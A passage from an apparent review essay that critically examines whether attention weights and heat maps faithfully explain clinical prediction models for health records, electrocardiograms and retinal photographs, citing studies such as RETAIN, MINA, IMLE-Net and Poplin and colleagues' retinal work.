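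The fall in predicted risk doesn't show that the drugs lower risk, because only the record changed. The patient did develop heart failure, so adding the drugs to the record made the prediction less accurate. The fall reflects an association that RETAIN learned from other patients, whose doctors had reasons for prescribing these drugs to some and not to others. Patients who get them may see a cardiologist more often, or be well enough to tolerate them. Either difference could go along with fewer diagnoses of heart failure even if the drugs had no effect on the heart. The bias could also run the other way, since doctors tend to give more drugs to sicker people. Finding out whether treatment lowers risk would take a randomized trial, or at least an analysis that accounts for why each patient got the drugs.

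The figure of 0.2474 isn't the patient's risk in an ordinary clinic either, because the researchers set the proportion of cases in the study at about 12 percent.

The contributions are still faithful to the model, because the drug codes did lower its score. But an accurate explanation of a model can be a bad basis for choosing a treatment.

### Tests with a known answer

A medically plausible explanation for one patient is weak evidence that an explanation method works, partly because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by generating synthetic data for which they knew the correct explanation. In their simplest test, each record consisted of three fluctuating time series with occasional spikes. The label changed from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular series, and nothing else affected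 it. A good importance score should be high for that spike and low everywhere else.

They measured this with an AUC, here the probability that an important observation gets a higher score than an unimportant one. RETAIN scored 0.249, worse than chance, though its score varied a lot between runs. Seven other methods, including ones that use gradients or replace inputs with random values, scored between 0.926 and 0.968. On two harder simulations, RETAIN scored 0.510 and 0.521, but most of the other methods were also close to chance. Only the researchers' own method did clearly better, with 0.798 and 0.720.

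RETAIN's very poor results are hard to interpret. RETAIN is a prediction model with a built-in explanation, while the other methods all explained a separate recurrent network that had almost perfect accuracy. If RETAIN had learned the task badly, its contributions could be faithful to a bad model and still miss the spike. In the harder simulations, the ground truth also counted an observation as important only at the moment when the underlying state changed. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that attention could find the right variable but kept marking it as important afterward. That is an error if the doctor wants to know what has just changed, but RETAIN's formula breaks down the whole current score, and an old observation can legitimately contribute to it.

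*DeLELSTM* (2023) found something similar when it compared RETAIN with two other attention models on sequences of measurements. Each variable's importance was nearly the same at most points in time, and the models barely distinguished between variables outside the top few. The paper suggests that the internal representations may be too similar from one step to the next. An explanation that stays the same would be of limited use to a doctor following a patient whose condition is changing, even if it were faithful.

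### Weights on single measurements

Some later designs drop the sequence and put attention weights directly on a patient's measurements. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, did this for 736 heart-failure patients at a hospital in Beijing, of whom 461 returned within a year. They had 105 features per patient, including laboratory results, heart measurements and drugs. Their network computes all 105 weights at once and multiplies each feature by its own weight:

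α = softmax(Wx + b), g = α ⊙ x

A network with one hidden layer then predicts from g whether the patient will be readmitted.

The attention model's AUC was 0.691, compared with 0.684 for logistic regression and 0.683 for a similar network without attention. The standard deviations were between 0.039 and 0.047, so the data don't show an advantage. Chen and colleagues also report a statistically significant difference between the models' predicted labels. But that test compares the predictions with each other, not with patient outcomes, so it can't show that any model was right more often.

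They argue that the model is interpretable because its weights agree with medical knowledge. NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that doctors use to assess heart failure, was among the ten most heavily weighted features for all 736 patients. In one patient its weight was 0.114, about twelve times the average for 105 features, while sodium, the next highest, had 0.035. But only three of the ten features that ranked highest overall were also in the top ten for logistic regression. The two models were almost equally accurate, so it's unclear which list to believe.

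The weights are harder to interpret because a hidden layer follows them and because they have no sign. Calcium channel blockers, a class of blood pressure drugs, were in the top ten for 374 patients. Chen and colleagues connect this with a guideline warning that the drugs may harm patients whose hearts pump weakly. But a high attention weight would look the same if the drugs *lowered* the predicted risk. RETAIN's contribution formula would have shown whether they raised or lowered it, but this network has no equivalent.

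Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series*, provide a somewhat better check. They grouped intensive-care measurements by organ and used attention both within and between the groups. When the model predicted respiratory failure, it gave the lung group a lot of attention. Within that group, the highest weights were on the oxygen in the air the patient was breathing and the oxygen saturation of the blood. Both are highly predictive because of how respiratory failure is defined, so we would expect an accurate model to use them. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a guideline, but the weights are averaged over all patients and times, so they are little help in explaining any one prediction. Kuznetsova and colleagues warn that attention may not be a perfect explanation, and recommend it for directing clinicians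 to the areas that need the most care.

### Time between visits

RETAIN in its basic form uses the order of the visits but not their dates, so two visits a week apart look the same as two visits a year apart. *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* gives the example of two heart attacks, whose significance can depend on the time between them. Choi and colleagues had tried supplying the time since the first visit to the networks that compute the weights, and the AUC for heart failure rose by 0.003. *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* instead added the number of days since the first or the previous visit to the input features. In RETAIN's formula, elapsed time would then get its own contribution, alongside those of the diagnoses and drugs.

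Other researchers built time into the attention. *ConCare* (2019) criticizes models that discount all old records at a fixed rate for assuming that recent records always matter more. A temperature reading may be irrelevant after a week, but a diagnosis of diabetes matters for years. *ConCare* therefore learns the effect of elapsed time separately for each feature. *TA-RNN* (Al Olaimat and Bozdag, 2024) also presents a recurrent network designed for irregular intervals between visits. Al Olaimat, Bozdag and Saeed (2025), in *TA‐RNN*, used the network to predict whether mild cognitive impairment would turn into Alzheimer's disease by the next visit, with two levels of attention for interpretability.

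These changes address a real weakness in the predictions but do little to establish what the weights mean. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (2026) adds a standard medical vocabulary and compares itself with earlier models by the level at which each can give explanations, such as for single features. That comparison doesn't show whether the explanations are right. *Asthma Exacerbation Prediction and Risk Factor Analysis*, which uses time-aware attention to predict asthma attacks, cites medical literature that supports some of the risk factors it found, and treats this as a sign that the method works. It presents other factors, which had little earlier evidence, as insights for further research. If both kinds of factor count as successes, it's hard to see what result could have counted against the method.

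*RetainVis* (2018) turned an extended version of RETAIN into an interactive program for exploring patient records. The program kept RETAIN's level of accuracy, and the evidence in its favor is that users could gain insights and form new hypotheses. That is a reasonable standard for a research tool because users can check a hypothesis against other data, but a doctor who needs to act on an alarm often can't do that.

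### Pairs of events

RETAIN gives each code a separate contribution, which is awkward when two events are dangerous only in combination. Kamal, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention*, tried to measure combinations directly. Their model, PAVE, applies self-attention to the events in a record and then uses a further set of attention weights γ to combine the results. The contribution of events i and j together is

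Cᵢⱼ = γᵢ αᵢⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that event i gives to event j.

This formula resembles RETAIN's but omits most of it. Cᵢⱼ includes nothing from the events' representations or the output layer, so it can't be negative and can be large for a pair that has no effect on the score. It also ignores that PAVE adds each event's own representation at full strength before combining the results. PAVE predicted sepsis and deaths in intensive care more accurately than its competitors. As evidence for the contributions, Kamal and colleagues report that the patterns with high values were medically meaningful.

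They also criticize RETAIN for losing the order of the visits when it averages them. The average has no order, but the weights depend on it, as shown by the fall from 0.2474 to 0.090 when the record is reversed.

### Chain-of-Influence

In *Chain-of-Influence*, Li and Padman (2025) tried to trace how one finding leads to another over time. In chronic kidney disease, for instance, declining kidney function may lead to a change of drugs, which affects later blood tests. Their network keeps RETAIN's linear embedding and two sets of weights, but it computes the weights with a function that keeps each one between 0 and 1, so the visit weights no longer sum to one. The network multiplies the embeddings by β, passes them through several layers of self-attention and multiplies the result by α. It then averages over the visits and feeds the average to a small network that makes the prediction.

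For each feature i at visit t, Li and Padman calculate a local contribution

C(t, i) = αₜ × (the sum over k of βₜₖ Eₖᵢ) × xₜᵢ

where k runs over the coordinates of the embedding. The formula closely resembles RETAIN's, but the output weights w are missing. In RETAIN they determine whether a coordinate raises or lowers the score. Here the coordinates are simply added together. If a feature has the values 1 and −1 in two coordinates with equal β, its contribution is zero, even though the later layers may make heavy use of both. And because those layers are nonlinear, the contributions don't add up to the score as they do in RETAIN. Self-attention also brings back the mixing of visits that Choi and colleagues had designed RETAIN to avoid.

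The influence of feature i at visit t on feature j at a later visit t′ is then

I = C(t, i) × A(t, t′) × C(t′, j)

A(t, t′) is the self-attention weight between the two visits, averaged over all layers. It is the only part of the formula that connects the two features, and it is the same for every pair of features at those visits. If diabetes and age had equal contributions at the fifth visit, they would have equal influence on hospital spending at the sixth. A strong link therefore means that both features had large contributions and the attention weight between the visits was high. It doesn't mean the network learned a relationship between diabetes and spending in particular.

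Li and Padman tested the model on 1,422 patients with chronic kidney disease, 86 of whom progressed to kidney failure, and on 65,366 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the MIMIC database. Its AUC was 0.960 for kidney failure and 0.950 for death in the hospital, compared with 0.930 and 0.944 for RETAIN. The visit weights were highest for the last two visits before kidney failure, which the nephrologists who worked with Li and Padman found sensible.

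They also tested the scores against the model's behavior, a check that most of the other designs lack. In the kidney data, masking the visit with the highest α changed the model's score by 0.42 on average, while masking a low-attention visit changed it by 0.08. For single features, ranked by their total contributions, the corresponding changes were 0.51 and 0.11. The intensive-care data gave similar results. So despite the gaps in the formula, its rankings identified inputs to which the network was sensitive.

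These tests support the visit weights and the feature rankings but not the chains. Testing a chain from diabetes at the fifth visit to spending at the sixth would require altering the diabetes entry and checking whether the spending entry's effect on the prediction changed. Li and Padman caution that the chains are statistical associations, not causal pathways. Each chain is calculated as a product of three numbers, and nobody has checked whether that product corresponds to an interaction inside the network.

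## Attention in electrocardiogram classification

Cardiologists diagnose many conditions from one particular feature of the electrocardiogram (ECG), so they often know which part of the trace should matter to a model's prediction. With RETAIN, nobody could say for certain which codes in a patient's record should have determined the prediction.

Every normal heartbeat produces the same series of waves on an ECG. A small P wave appears when the heart's upper chambers activate. A tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex appears when the lower chambers activate, and a rounded T wave appears as they recover. The ST segment lies between the QRS complex and the T wave. The top of the spike is the R peak, and the time between consecutive R peaks is the RR interval. A standard hospital ECG records ten seconds in twelve leads, each of which shows the heart's electrical activity from a different angle.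 Portable devices often record only one lead.

In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, the P waves disappear and the RR intervals become irregular. A past heart attack in the lower wall of the heart changes leads II, III and aVF. Doctors can mark such evidence by hand. For *SIM-ECG* (2021), KC, Zhang and colleagues collected doctors' marks on the first three seconds of 1,359 recordings and trained a network to respond less to everything outside them. In a blind comparison, their medical team always preferred this network's heat maps to those of a network trained without the marks. This preference isn't surprising, because the maps showed gradients, which the training had pushed toward the marks.

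A network can use different evidence from the evidence doctors use. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) trained a network that could tell a person's sex from an ECG with 89 percent accuracy, which is nearly impossible for a cardiologist. An attention map that misses the textbook evidence may therefore still accurately show what the network used.

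### Weights on heartbeats

*Deep Learning in Cardiology* uses a system from *Beat by Beat* (Schwab, Scebba and colleagues, 2017) as its ECG example of attention. The task was to sort single-lead recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm disorders and recordings too noisy to read. The 12,186 recordings came from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition whose organizers kept 3,658 of them private for the final test.

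The system finds the R peaks and cuts out a 0.66-second window around each, which reduces the average recording from 9,000 voltages to 33 beats. It describes each beat by features such as the time since the previous beat, the height of the R peak, the duration of the QRS complex and a compressed version of the beat's shape. Recurrent networks with up to five layers process the beats in order. Some of these networks have a soft attention layer that assigns a weight to each beat's hidden state.

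The system had an average F1 score of 0.79, with 0.90 for normal rhythm, 0.79 for atrial fibrillation and 0.68 for other disorders. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the true cases and is usually right when it reports one.

Schwab and colleagues showed the attention weights for two recordings. In a normal one, every beat had about the same weight. In the other, which had a sudden long pause between beats, a network trained to recognize "other" disorders put most of its weight at the pause. A cardiologist would also look there, but the layer can only weight whole beats, and the length of the pause is one feature of the beat after it. The weight doesn't show whether that feature or the beat's shape mattered, and the hidden state may also contain information about other beats. The even weights in the normal recording are even harder to interpret. They are consistent with a regular rhythm,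 which is a property of the whole recording, but an attention layer that had learned nothing would also weight the beats evenly.

Each of these maps also came from a single network that made one yes-or-no prediction. Another network made the final prediction by combining the outputs of 15 recurrent networks and four statistical models with some features of the whole recording, so a map explained at best one of those outputs. Schwab and colleagues didn't test whether altering a heavily weighted beat would change the prediction.

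Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, objected that attention doesn't reveal the logic of the attention layer itself. They studied a recurrent network without attention that classified single heartbeats, and searched for the smallest deletion from the signal that would most reduce the network's score for the correct class. In right bundle branch block, a conduction fault on the right side of the heart, the deletion covered the wide S wave (the downward part after the R peak), which a cardiologist confirmed is typical of the condition. The network was only 80.3 percent accurate, but the method did measure what its score depended on.

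### MINA

*MINA* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used attention at three levels to detect atrial fibrillation. It used the competition's 8,528 public recordings, 738 of which showed the disorder, and cut them to ten seconds.

MINA filters the trace into frequency bands and divides each band into 60 segments, each a sixth of a second long. A convolutional layer turns each segment into ten vectors, and "beat-level" attention weights α combine these into one. A bidirectional recurrent network then processes the 60 resulting vectors, and "rhythm-level" weights β combine its hidden states. Finally, "frequency-level" weights γ combine the bands.

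Hong and colleagues also used medical knowledge to design the scores that determine the attention weights. The beat-level score depends partly on how steep the trace is, the rhythm-level score on how much the voltage varies within the segment, and the frequency-level score on the energy in the band. Training determines how much each quantity affects its score.

MINA had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.904 for a similar network without attention. Adding only beat-level and rhythm-level attention to that network gave 0.907, a difference well within the variation between runs. So most of MINA's advantage must have come from the frequency bands and the medical knowledge. A random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, reached 0.939 with expert-designed features.

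For one patient with atrial fibrillation, Hong and colleagues compared MINA's weights with the trace by eye. The beat-level weights were high at QRS complexes and where P waves were missing. The rhythm-level weights were high at an unusually long RR interval. This agrees with how cardiologists recognize the disorder, but some of the agreement comes from MINA's design. MINA calculates its weights partly from the steepness of the trace, which is greatest at the QRS complex.

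Hong and colleagues then added slow drift or random noise to the same trace. The weights in the most informative band kept a similar pattern, and over the whole test set MINA lost less accuracy than the other models. They took this as evidence of interpretability as well as robustness. But the drift was half a wave spread over ten seconds, so it changed the difference between neighboring voltages by at most about a thousandth of the drift's height. The filters also put such a slow change into the lowest band. We would therefore expect the weights to keep a similar pattern under drift whether or not they explained the prediction. A better test would have altered the parts of the trace with the highest weights.

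### What time and frequency weights can locate

Each vector weighted by α covers about 0.11 seconds of the trace, slightly more than a typical QRS complex. No recurrent network has mixed in information from other beats at that stage, so a high α can point to a single wave. But the ten weights in each segment sum to one, so a flat segment receives as much total beat-level attention as one with a QRS complex, and weights from different segments are not comparable.

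The rhythm-level weights β are comparable across segments, but they multiply hidden states that can contain information from the whole ten seconds. So a high β doesn't identify a single wave, or even reliably a single beat. *HAN-ECG* (Mousavi and Afghah, 2020) also uses three levels of attention for atrial fibrillation, with a bidirectional recurrent network before the attention at every level, so even its finest weights can reflect neighboring parts of the trace.

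A frequency weight γ applies to a band over the whole recording, so it can't show when anything happened. It can identify a particular wave only if the band is narrow. In one passage, Hong and colleagues describe the band with the most attention as 10 to 50 hertz, where the QRS complex dominates. In another, they describe it as 0.5 to 50 hertz. The wider band contains the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, so a high weight on it would show only that MINA weighted the heartbeat more than slow drift and high-frequency noise.

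### Weights on leads

*IMLE-Net* (Reddy, Talwar and colleagues, 2022) added attention over leads, using PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 twelve-lead recordings. The model processes each lead separately, applying attention within half-second segments and then between them to produce one vector per lead. A final attention layer combines the twelve vectors, and a linear output layer makes the predictions. The average AUC across five broad groups of diagnoses was 0.922, slightly above the best competitor's 0.916.

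Reddy and colleagues checked the lead weights on a narrower task with two types of heart attack and normal recordings. They presented one patient with a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart. The weights were highest for leads II, III and aVF, and an independent clinician confirmed the result. One patient is too few to show how often the weights identify the right leads.

Still, these weights have an advantage over β, because each vector comes from a single lead. As with RETAIN, multiplying a lead's weight by the linear layer's output for its vector would give a signed contribution for each diagnosis. Reddy and colleagues showed only the weights, which have no sign and are the same for every diagnosis.

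However, the leads carry overlapping information. Six of the twelve are limb leads, and four of those are fixed combinations of the other two. Lead III, for instance, is lead II minus lead I. Evidence of a heart attack in lead III may reach the output through lead II or aVF, so a low weight on lead III doesn't mean the model didn't use that evidence. When Reddy and colleagues gave the model only limb leads, its AUC was 0.887 with all six and 0.884 with just leads I, II and III, as we would expect if the other three added almost nothing.

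In *MSAIC-Net*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use attention in a network that detects scars and other damage in the heart muscle, but not to explain its predictions. They argue that attention scores need not measure how much a prediction depends on a lead. Instead, they disturb one lead at a time and measure how much the trained network's predictions change. The result is an average for a group of patients, and it can understate a lead's importance when leads overlap, since the network may find the same information in another lead.

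### Gradient maps called attention maps

Hicks and colleagues call their explanations "attention maps", but their convolutional network has no attention layer. Their method, ECGradCAM, adapts Grad-CAM, which computes a heat map from gradients after training. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the chosen output responds to each feature that a late layer has detected along the trace. It multiplies the features by these responses and adds them up, so the map is bright where features important to that output are active. ECGradCAM does this for every lead and averages the results, so its maps show which parts of the trace mattered but not which leads.

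The network uses attention weights, but not Grad-CAM values, to compute its prediction. Each Grad-CAM map also explains only one output, so a network with five possible diagnoses has five maps. IMLE-Net has one set of lead weights for all its diagnoses. Evidence that one kind of map is faithful is therefore little evidence that the other is.

Other papers also blur the difference. *A Deep Learning Method for Beat-Level Risk Analysis* (2024) uses a class activation map, a relative of Grad-CAM, and describes it as showing "the model's attention". *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* classes Grad-CAM among explanations that use a model's internal weights, a description that fits attention better. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* is a mixed case because it computes Grad-CAM on the last self-attention block of a transformer.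 *A Hybrid CNN–State-Space–Attention Backbone with Joint-Embedding Predictive Pretraining for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2026) distinguishes the two, showing a gradient map for the predicted class next to an attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information moves between positions.

Hicks and colleagues tested what their networks depended on by blanking out one wave at a time. One network measured the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and the maps highlighted both ends. Its average error rose from 3.1 to 31.8 milliseconds without the QRS complex and to 47.4 without the T wave, but only to 3.2 without the P wave. For the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, the map also highlighted the T wave, but blanking that wave raised the error only from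 2.7 to 3.8 milliseconds.

When the network predicted a person's sex, the maps mainly highlighted the QRS complex, especially the downward slope after the R peak. Accuracy fell from 88.8 to 62.4 percent without the QRS complex, but also to 79.8 percent without the T wave. Part of each drop may have occurred because beats with a missing wave are unlike anything in the training data. The maps also didn't fully explain which features of the signal the network used. When Hicks and colleagues gave a simple model the duration of the QRS complex and the heights and timing of its R and S waves, it was only 73 percent accurate.

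### Audits against cardiologists' criteria

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, tested explanation methods on a task where the right explanation was nearly certain before using them on diagnoses. They trained convolutional networks to measure the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave in each lead. If a network measures the T wave in lead V1, a good explanation should point mainly to that wave in that lead.

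Wagner and colleagues compared gradient importance, Grad-CAM and two other methods on two network designs. They report that only gradient importance had its highest values around the correct wave in all six experiments. The other methods tended to highlight the R peak even when the network was measuring a P or T wave, though Wagner and colleagues concede that a network might use the R peak to work out its position in the beat. The result may also depend on the network. Hicks and colleagues' version of Grad-CAM correctly marked the top of the T wave, while van der Westhuizen and Lasenby found gradients a poor guide to their recurrent network.

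For each diagnosis in PTB-XL, Wagner and colleagues then averaged the gradient maps over the 100 recordings with the highest predictions. For a past heart attack in the lower wall, the networks responded most to the beginning of the QRS complex in leads II, III, aVF and aVL. The usual criterion is a deep, long Q wave (the first downward part of the complex) in leads II, III and aVF. For a thickened left ventricle, the highest values were at the R peaks in leads V5, V1 and V6. A common rule for this condition adds the height of the R peak in V5 to the depth of the S wave in V1, but the maps gave little sign that the networks used the S wave.

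The main criterion for left bundle branch block, a conduction fault on the left side of the heart, is a QRS complex at least 120 milliseconds wide. The heat maps highlighted the R peak in V1, but a doctor could not tell from them whether the peak's height, its shape or the width of the complex mattered. Wagner and colleagues tested the width separately by training a simple classifier to separate the networks' internal representations of recordings with and without a wide QRS complex. This gave them a direction that represented width, and moving a representation in that direction consistently raised the prediction of left bundle branch block.

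This audit covered gradient-based methods and not attention weights, but the same test would work for attention. Someone could train IMLE-Net to measure the T wave in lead V1 and check whether its attention weights concentrate on that wave.

### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on ECG transformers has begun to measure attention maps over many recordings. *PhysioWave* (2025) reports that, for ST-segment abnormalities, 78 percent of the peaks in its maps fell between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the QRS complex. At 64 beats a minute, that window is about a fifth of the time between beats, so the peaks are clearly not random. But the window doesn't closely match the ST segment. Median durations in the training population used by Hicks and colleagues imply that the T wave ended about 316 milliseconds after the QRS complex, so the window would include much of the T wave.

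*PhysioWave* suggests that cardiologists can use such maps to verify that a diagnosis is based on the right part of the trace. But *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), which studies ultrasound videos of the heart, points out that overlap compares a map with an expert's annotation, neither of which involves the model. It therefore adds a score based on removing regions from the input, and this score distinguished two network designs that overlap did not.

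Some designs steer attention toward the expected waves, which makes agreement with those waves even less informative. *CardioPatternFormer* (2025) estimates the phase of the heartbeat at each position and adjusts the attention scores accordingly. *IECG* (2026) penalizes the network when its attention rollout differs from the clinically relevant segments. In atrial fibrillation, it marks where the P wave should have been, so the map can show that the wave is missing. This may make the maps easier for doctors to use, but a network trained to highlight the right waves will highlight them whether or not its diagnosis depends on them.

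*LEAP-LLM* (2026), which connects ECGs to a language model, averages its attention over the PTB-XL test recordings by lead and by phase of the heartbeat. It interprets the results as the model's selection of leads and rightly states that they don't establish causal importance. The weights also sum to one over the twelve leads at every moment, so a flat stretch of the trace gets as much total attention as a QRS complex. They can therefore show which leads the model weights most at a given moment, but not which moment mattered most.

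*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) compares attention maps for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives from a model that detects a weakly pumping heart. Attention was highest at the QRS complex in all four groups. Just after the complex, there was some attention when the model predicted the condition and little when it didn't, regardless of whether the patient had the condition. A faithful map could well show this pattern, since it would reflect the model's prediction and not the patient's true condition. But the maps would give a doctor little help in identifying false positives, because they looked much the same as the maps for true positives.

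## Attention maps of the retina

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, where doctors can see a patient's blood vessels directly. The vessels spread out from the optic disc, a bright circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The macula, a darker area to one side of the disc, is responsible for sharp central vision and has the fovea at its center. Specialists know which marks to look for when diagnosing diseases of the eye itself, but they couldn't tell a person's sex from the photograph or estimate heart risk from it with any precision. When neural networks learned to do both, attention maps seemed to offer a way to find which parts of the photograph contained the information.

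### Cardiovascular risk from a photograph

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a long-term study of British volunteers. They tested the networks on 12,026 other Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients.

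The networks used Inception-v3, a convolutional design with 22 million learned numbers. One model predicted sex and smoking together, and another predicted age, blood pressure, body mass index and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The researchers averaged the outputs of ten networks to improve the results.

On the Biobank photographs, the predicted age was off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age. The AUC was 0.97 for sex and 0.71 for smoking. Predicted systolic blood pressure was off by 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 mmHg for guessing the average. Predictions of body mass index and HbA1c were only slightly better than guessing the average. *The German National Cohort* reports similar performance for age, sex and blood pressure from newer networks trained on a different collection of photographs.

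Poplin and colleagues also trained a model to predict major cardiac events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Only 105 patients in the test set had an event, so both figures are uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. Combining the model's prediction with SCORE gave 0.72, no better than SCORE alone. Age alone gave 0.66. A network can estimate age from the photograph, so some of the model's 0.70 may come from older people having more heart attacks.

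### The ophthalmologists' ratings

Poplin and colleagues used soft attention, a method developed for translation and image captions, to find out which parts of the eye the predictions came from. They made 100 attention maps for each predicted factor, shuffled them together and showed them to three ophthalmologists, who checked off one or more features that each map highlighted. The ophthalmologists didn't know which prediction each map was meant to explain. They could mark a map as "nonspecific" if, for example, it showed even attention everywhere or a bright ring around the edge of the photograph.

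| Predicted factor | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Current smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| HbA1c | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

This was a much better study than the usual display of one or two selected maps. The raters didn't know the task, so they couldn't check off vessels just because they expected blood pressure to show there. They found vessels highlighted in only one of the 100 maps for body mass index, so a map doesn't seem to highlight vessels just because they run across most of a retinal photograph.

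The ratings are still coarse. "Blood vessels" could refer to the vessels' width, color, number or twists, or to the tissue next to them. More than half of the maps for systolic pressure also had nonspecific features. The table has no row for cardiac events, the prediction with the most obvious clinical use.

### Maps from a substitute network

According to the methods section, Poplin and colleagues trained a separate, smaller attention network for each factor on the same photographs, and used these networks only to draw the maps. The maps didn't come from the Inception-v3 networks, which limits what they can explain about those networks' predictions. Poplin and colleagues describe the smaller networks as less powerful and don't report how accurate they were.

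At most, the maps show which regions received weight in a different network trained on the same task, so they can't show how the reported model reached its predictions. They are still useful for deciding where to look for a signal. If a small network can estimate blood pressure while giving most of its weight to the vessels, then the vessels probably contain information about blood pressure, and a physiologist could follow that up by measuring them. But this inference depends on the small network being reasonably accurate and on its weights reflecting what it used.

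The blood pressure results show why the missing accuracy figures matter. The Inception-v3 model accounted for 36 percent of the variation in systolic pressure and 32 percent of the variation in diastolic pressure, and it predicted both from the same internal features. Yet the maps highlighted vessels 98 percent of the time for systolic pressure and 29 percent for diastolic. The diastolic maps would look the same whether the evidence for diastolic pressure is spread over the whole retina, as Poplin and colleagues suggest, or the small network for diastolic pressure learned so little that its weights stayed even, like those of an untrained attention layer.

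Poplin and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that their models "used distinct aspects of the anatomy" for each prediction. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), which looks for visible differences between male and female retinas, repeats this claim. It cites the figures of 78 and 71 percent as evidence that the trained model predicts sex mainly from the optic disc and the vessels.

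Two networks trained on the same photographs can produce different maps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification*, trained three convolutional designs on photographs of the same patients with diabetes and drew Grad-CAM maps. One design mostly highlighted the fovea, another the vessels, and the third the optic disc when it predicted kidney problems. All three predicted poorly, which may have made the differences larger. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) also found differences with soft attention, when the same method of combining patches was used with several encoders. The weights were even across the whole image with one encoder but favored the central retina with others. The paper takes the even weights to mean that all patches were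 equally important, but the weights alone can't establish that.

*Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* describes a system that combines several networks to predict which gene causes a patient's eye disease. Its attention maps come from one of those networks, which makes them better than maps from a substitute model, though they can still leave a lot out. Experts found that the maps consistently covered diseased areas, but the other networks may have relied on something else.

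### Glaucoma detection with supervised attention

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and ophthalmologists look for signs of it in and around the optic disc. Li, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Based Glaucoma Detection*, trained a network to attend to the same places. They collected 5,824 photographs, 2,392 of them from eyes with glaucoma, and showed blurred versions to four ophthalmologists, who cleared small circles with a mouse until they could make a diagnosis. On average, the doctors cleared 14.3 percent of the image. Each doctor's map of cleared areas correlated with the average of the others' maps at between 0.59 and 0.69.

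The network has three parts. The first predicts the doctors' attention map, with a value between 0 and 1 for each location rather than weights that sum to one. Training penalizes the difference between the predicted map and the real one, and at first this penalty counts twenty times as much as either of the others. The second part looks for signs of disease in the photograph after the first map has dimmed the areas that doctors ignore. It then uses gradients to draw its own map V of the pixels that mattered. Li and colleagues added this step because doctors may overlook useful evidence. The third part makes the diagnosis, multiplying its features F by

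0.5 V + 0.5

at each location. A location where V is zero therefore keeps half its strength, so a dark area on the map may still have affected the diagnosis.

On new photographs, the predicted attention maps had an average correlation of 0.934 with the doctors' maps. This shows that the first part learned its task, but not that the diagnosis depends on the right regions. The same limitation applies to the ECG networks trained to highlight particular waves. The gradient map had a correlation of 0.581 with the doctors' maps, but this is not fully independent evidence, because the network's input had already been dimmed outside the doctors' regions. When Li and colleagues removed the first part, the gradient map spread over the whole photograph, and the network still diagnosed 87.1 percent of the test photographs correctly. Most of the agreement with doctors therefore came from the training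 on their maps.

The full network was 95.3 percent accurate, compared with 94.0 percent for a version with only the doctors' attention and 90.8 percent for one without either map. This improvement is a good reason to train on doctors' attention, and it shows that the maps affect the output in general. It doesn't show whether a particular map explains a particular patient's diagnosis. Testing that would require changing the highlighted area in that patient's photograph.

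*Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* trains attention on outlines of individual lesions. It then gradually replaces the most heavily weighted pixels with the average color of the retina and records how far the predicted probability falls. The paper includes this check because an attention map "can look right without driving the prediction".

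### RETFound and other transformers

Newer retinal systems often use vision transformers, which cut a photograph into square patches and let each patch draw on the others through self-attention. The best known is RETFound. In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) trained one version of it on 904,170 unlabeled color photographs and another on 736,442 unlabeled scans of the retina's layers. During training, three quarters of each image was hidden and the network had to reconstruct the hidden part. Other researchers can adapt the network to a specific task with far fewer labeled examples.

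RETFound, adapted to color photographs from a London eye hospital, predicted heart failure within three years with an AUC of 0.794 and heart attacks with an AUC of 0.737. Zhou and colleagues showed example heat maps in which the optic nerve stood out for such diseases. They made the maps with RELPROP, which combines gradients with relevance scores that it traces back through the network, so these aren't plain attention maps.

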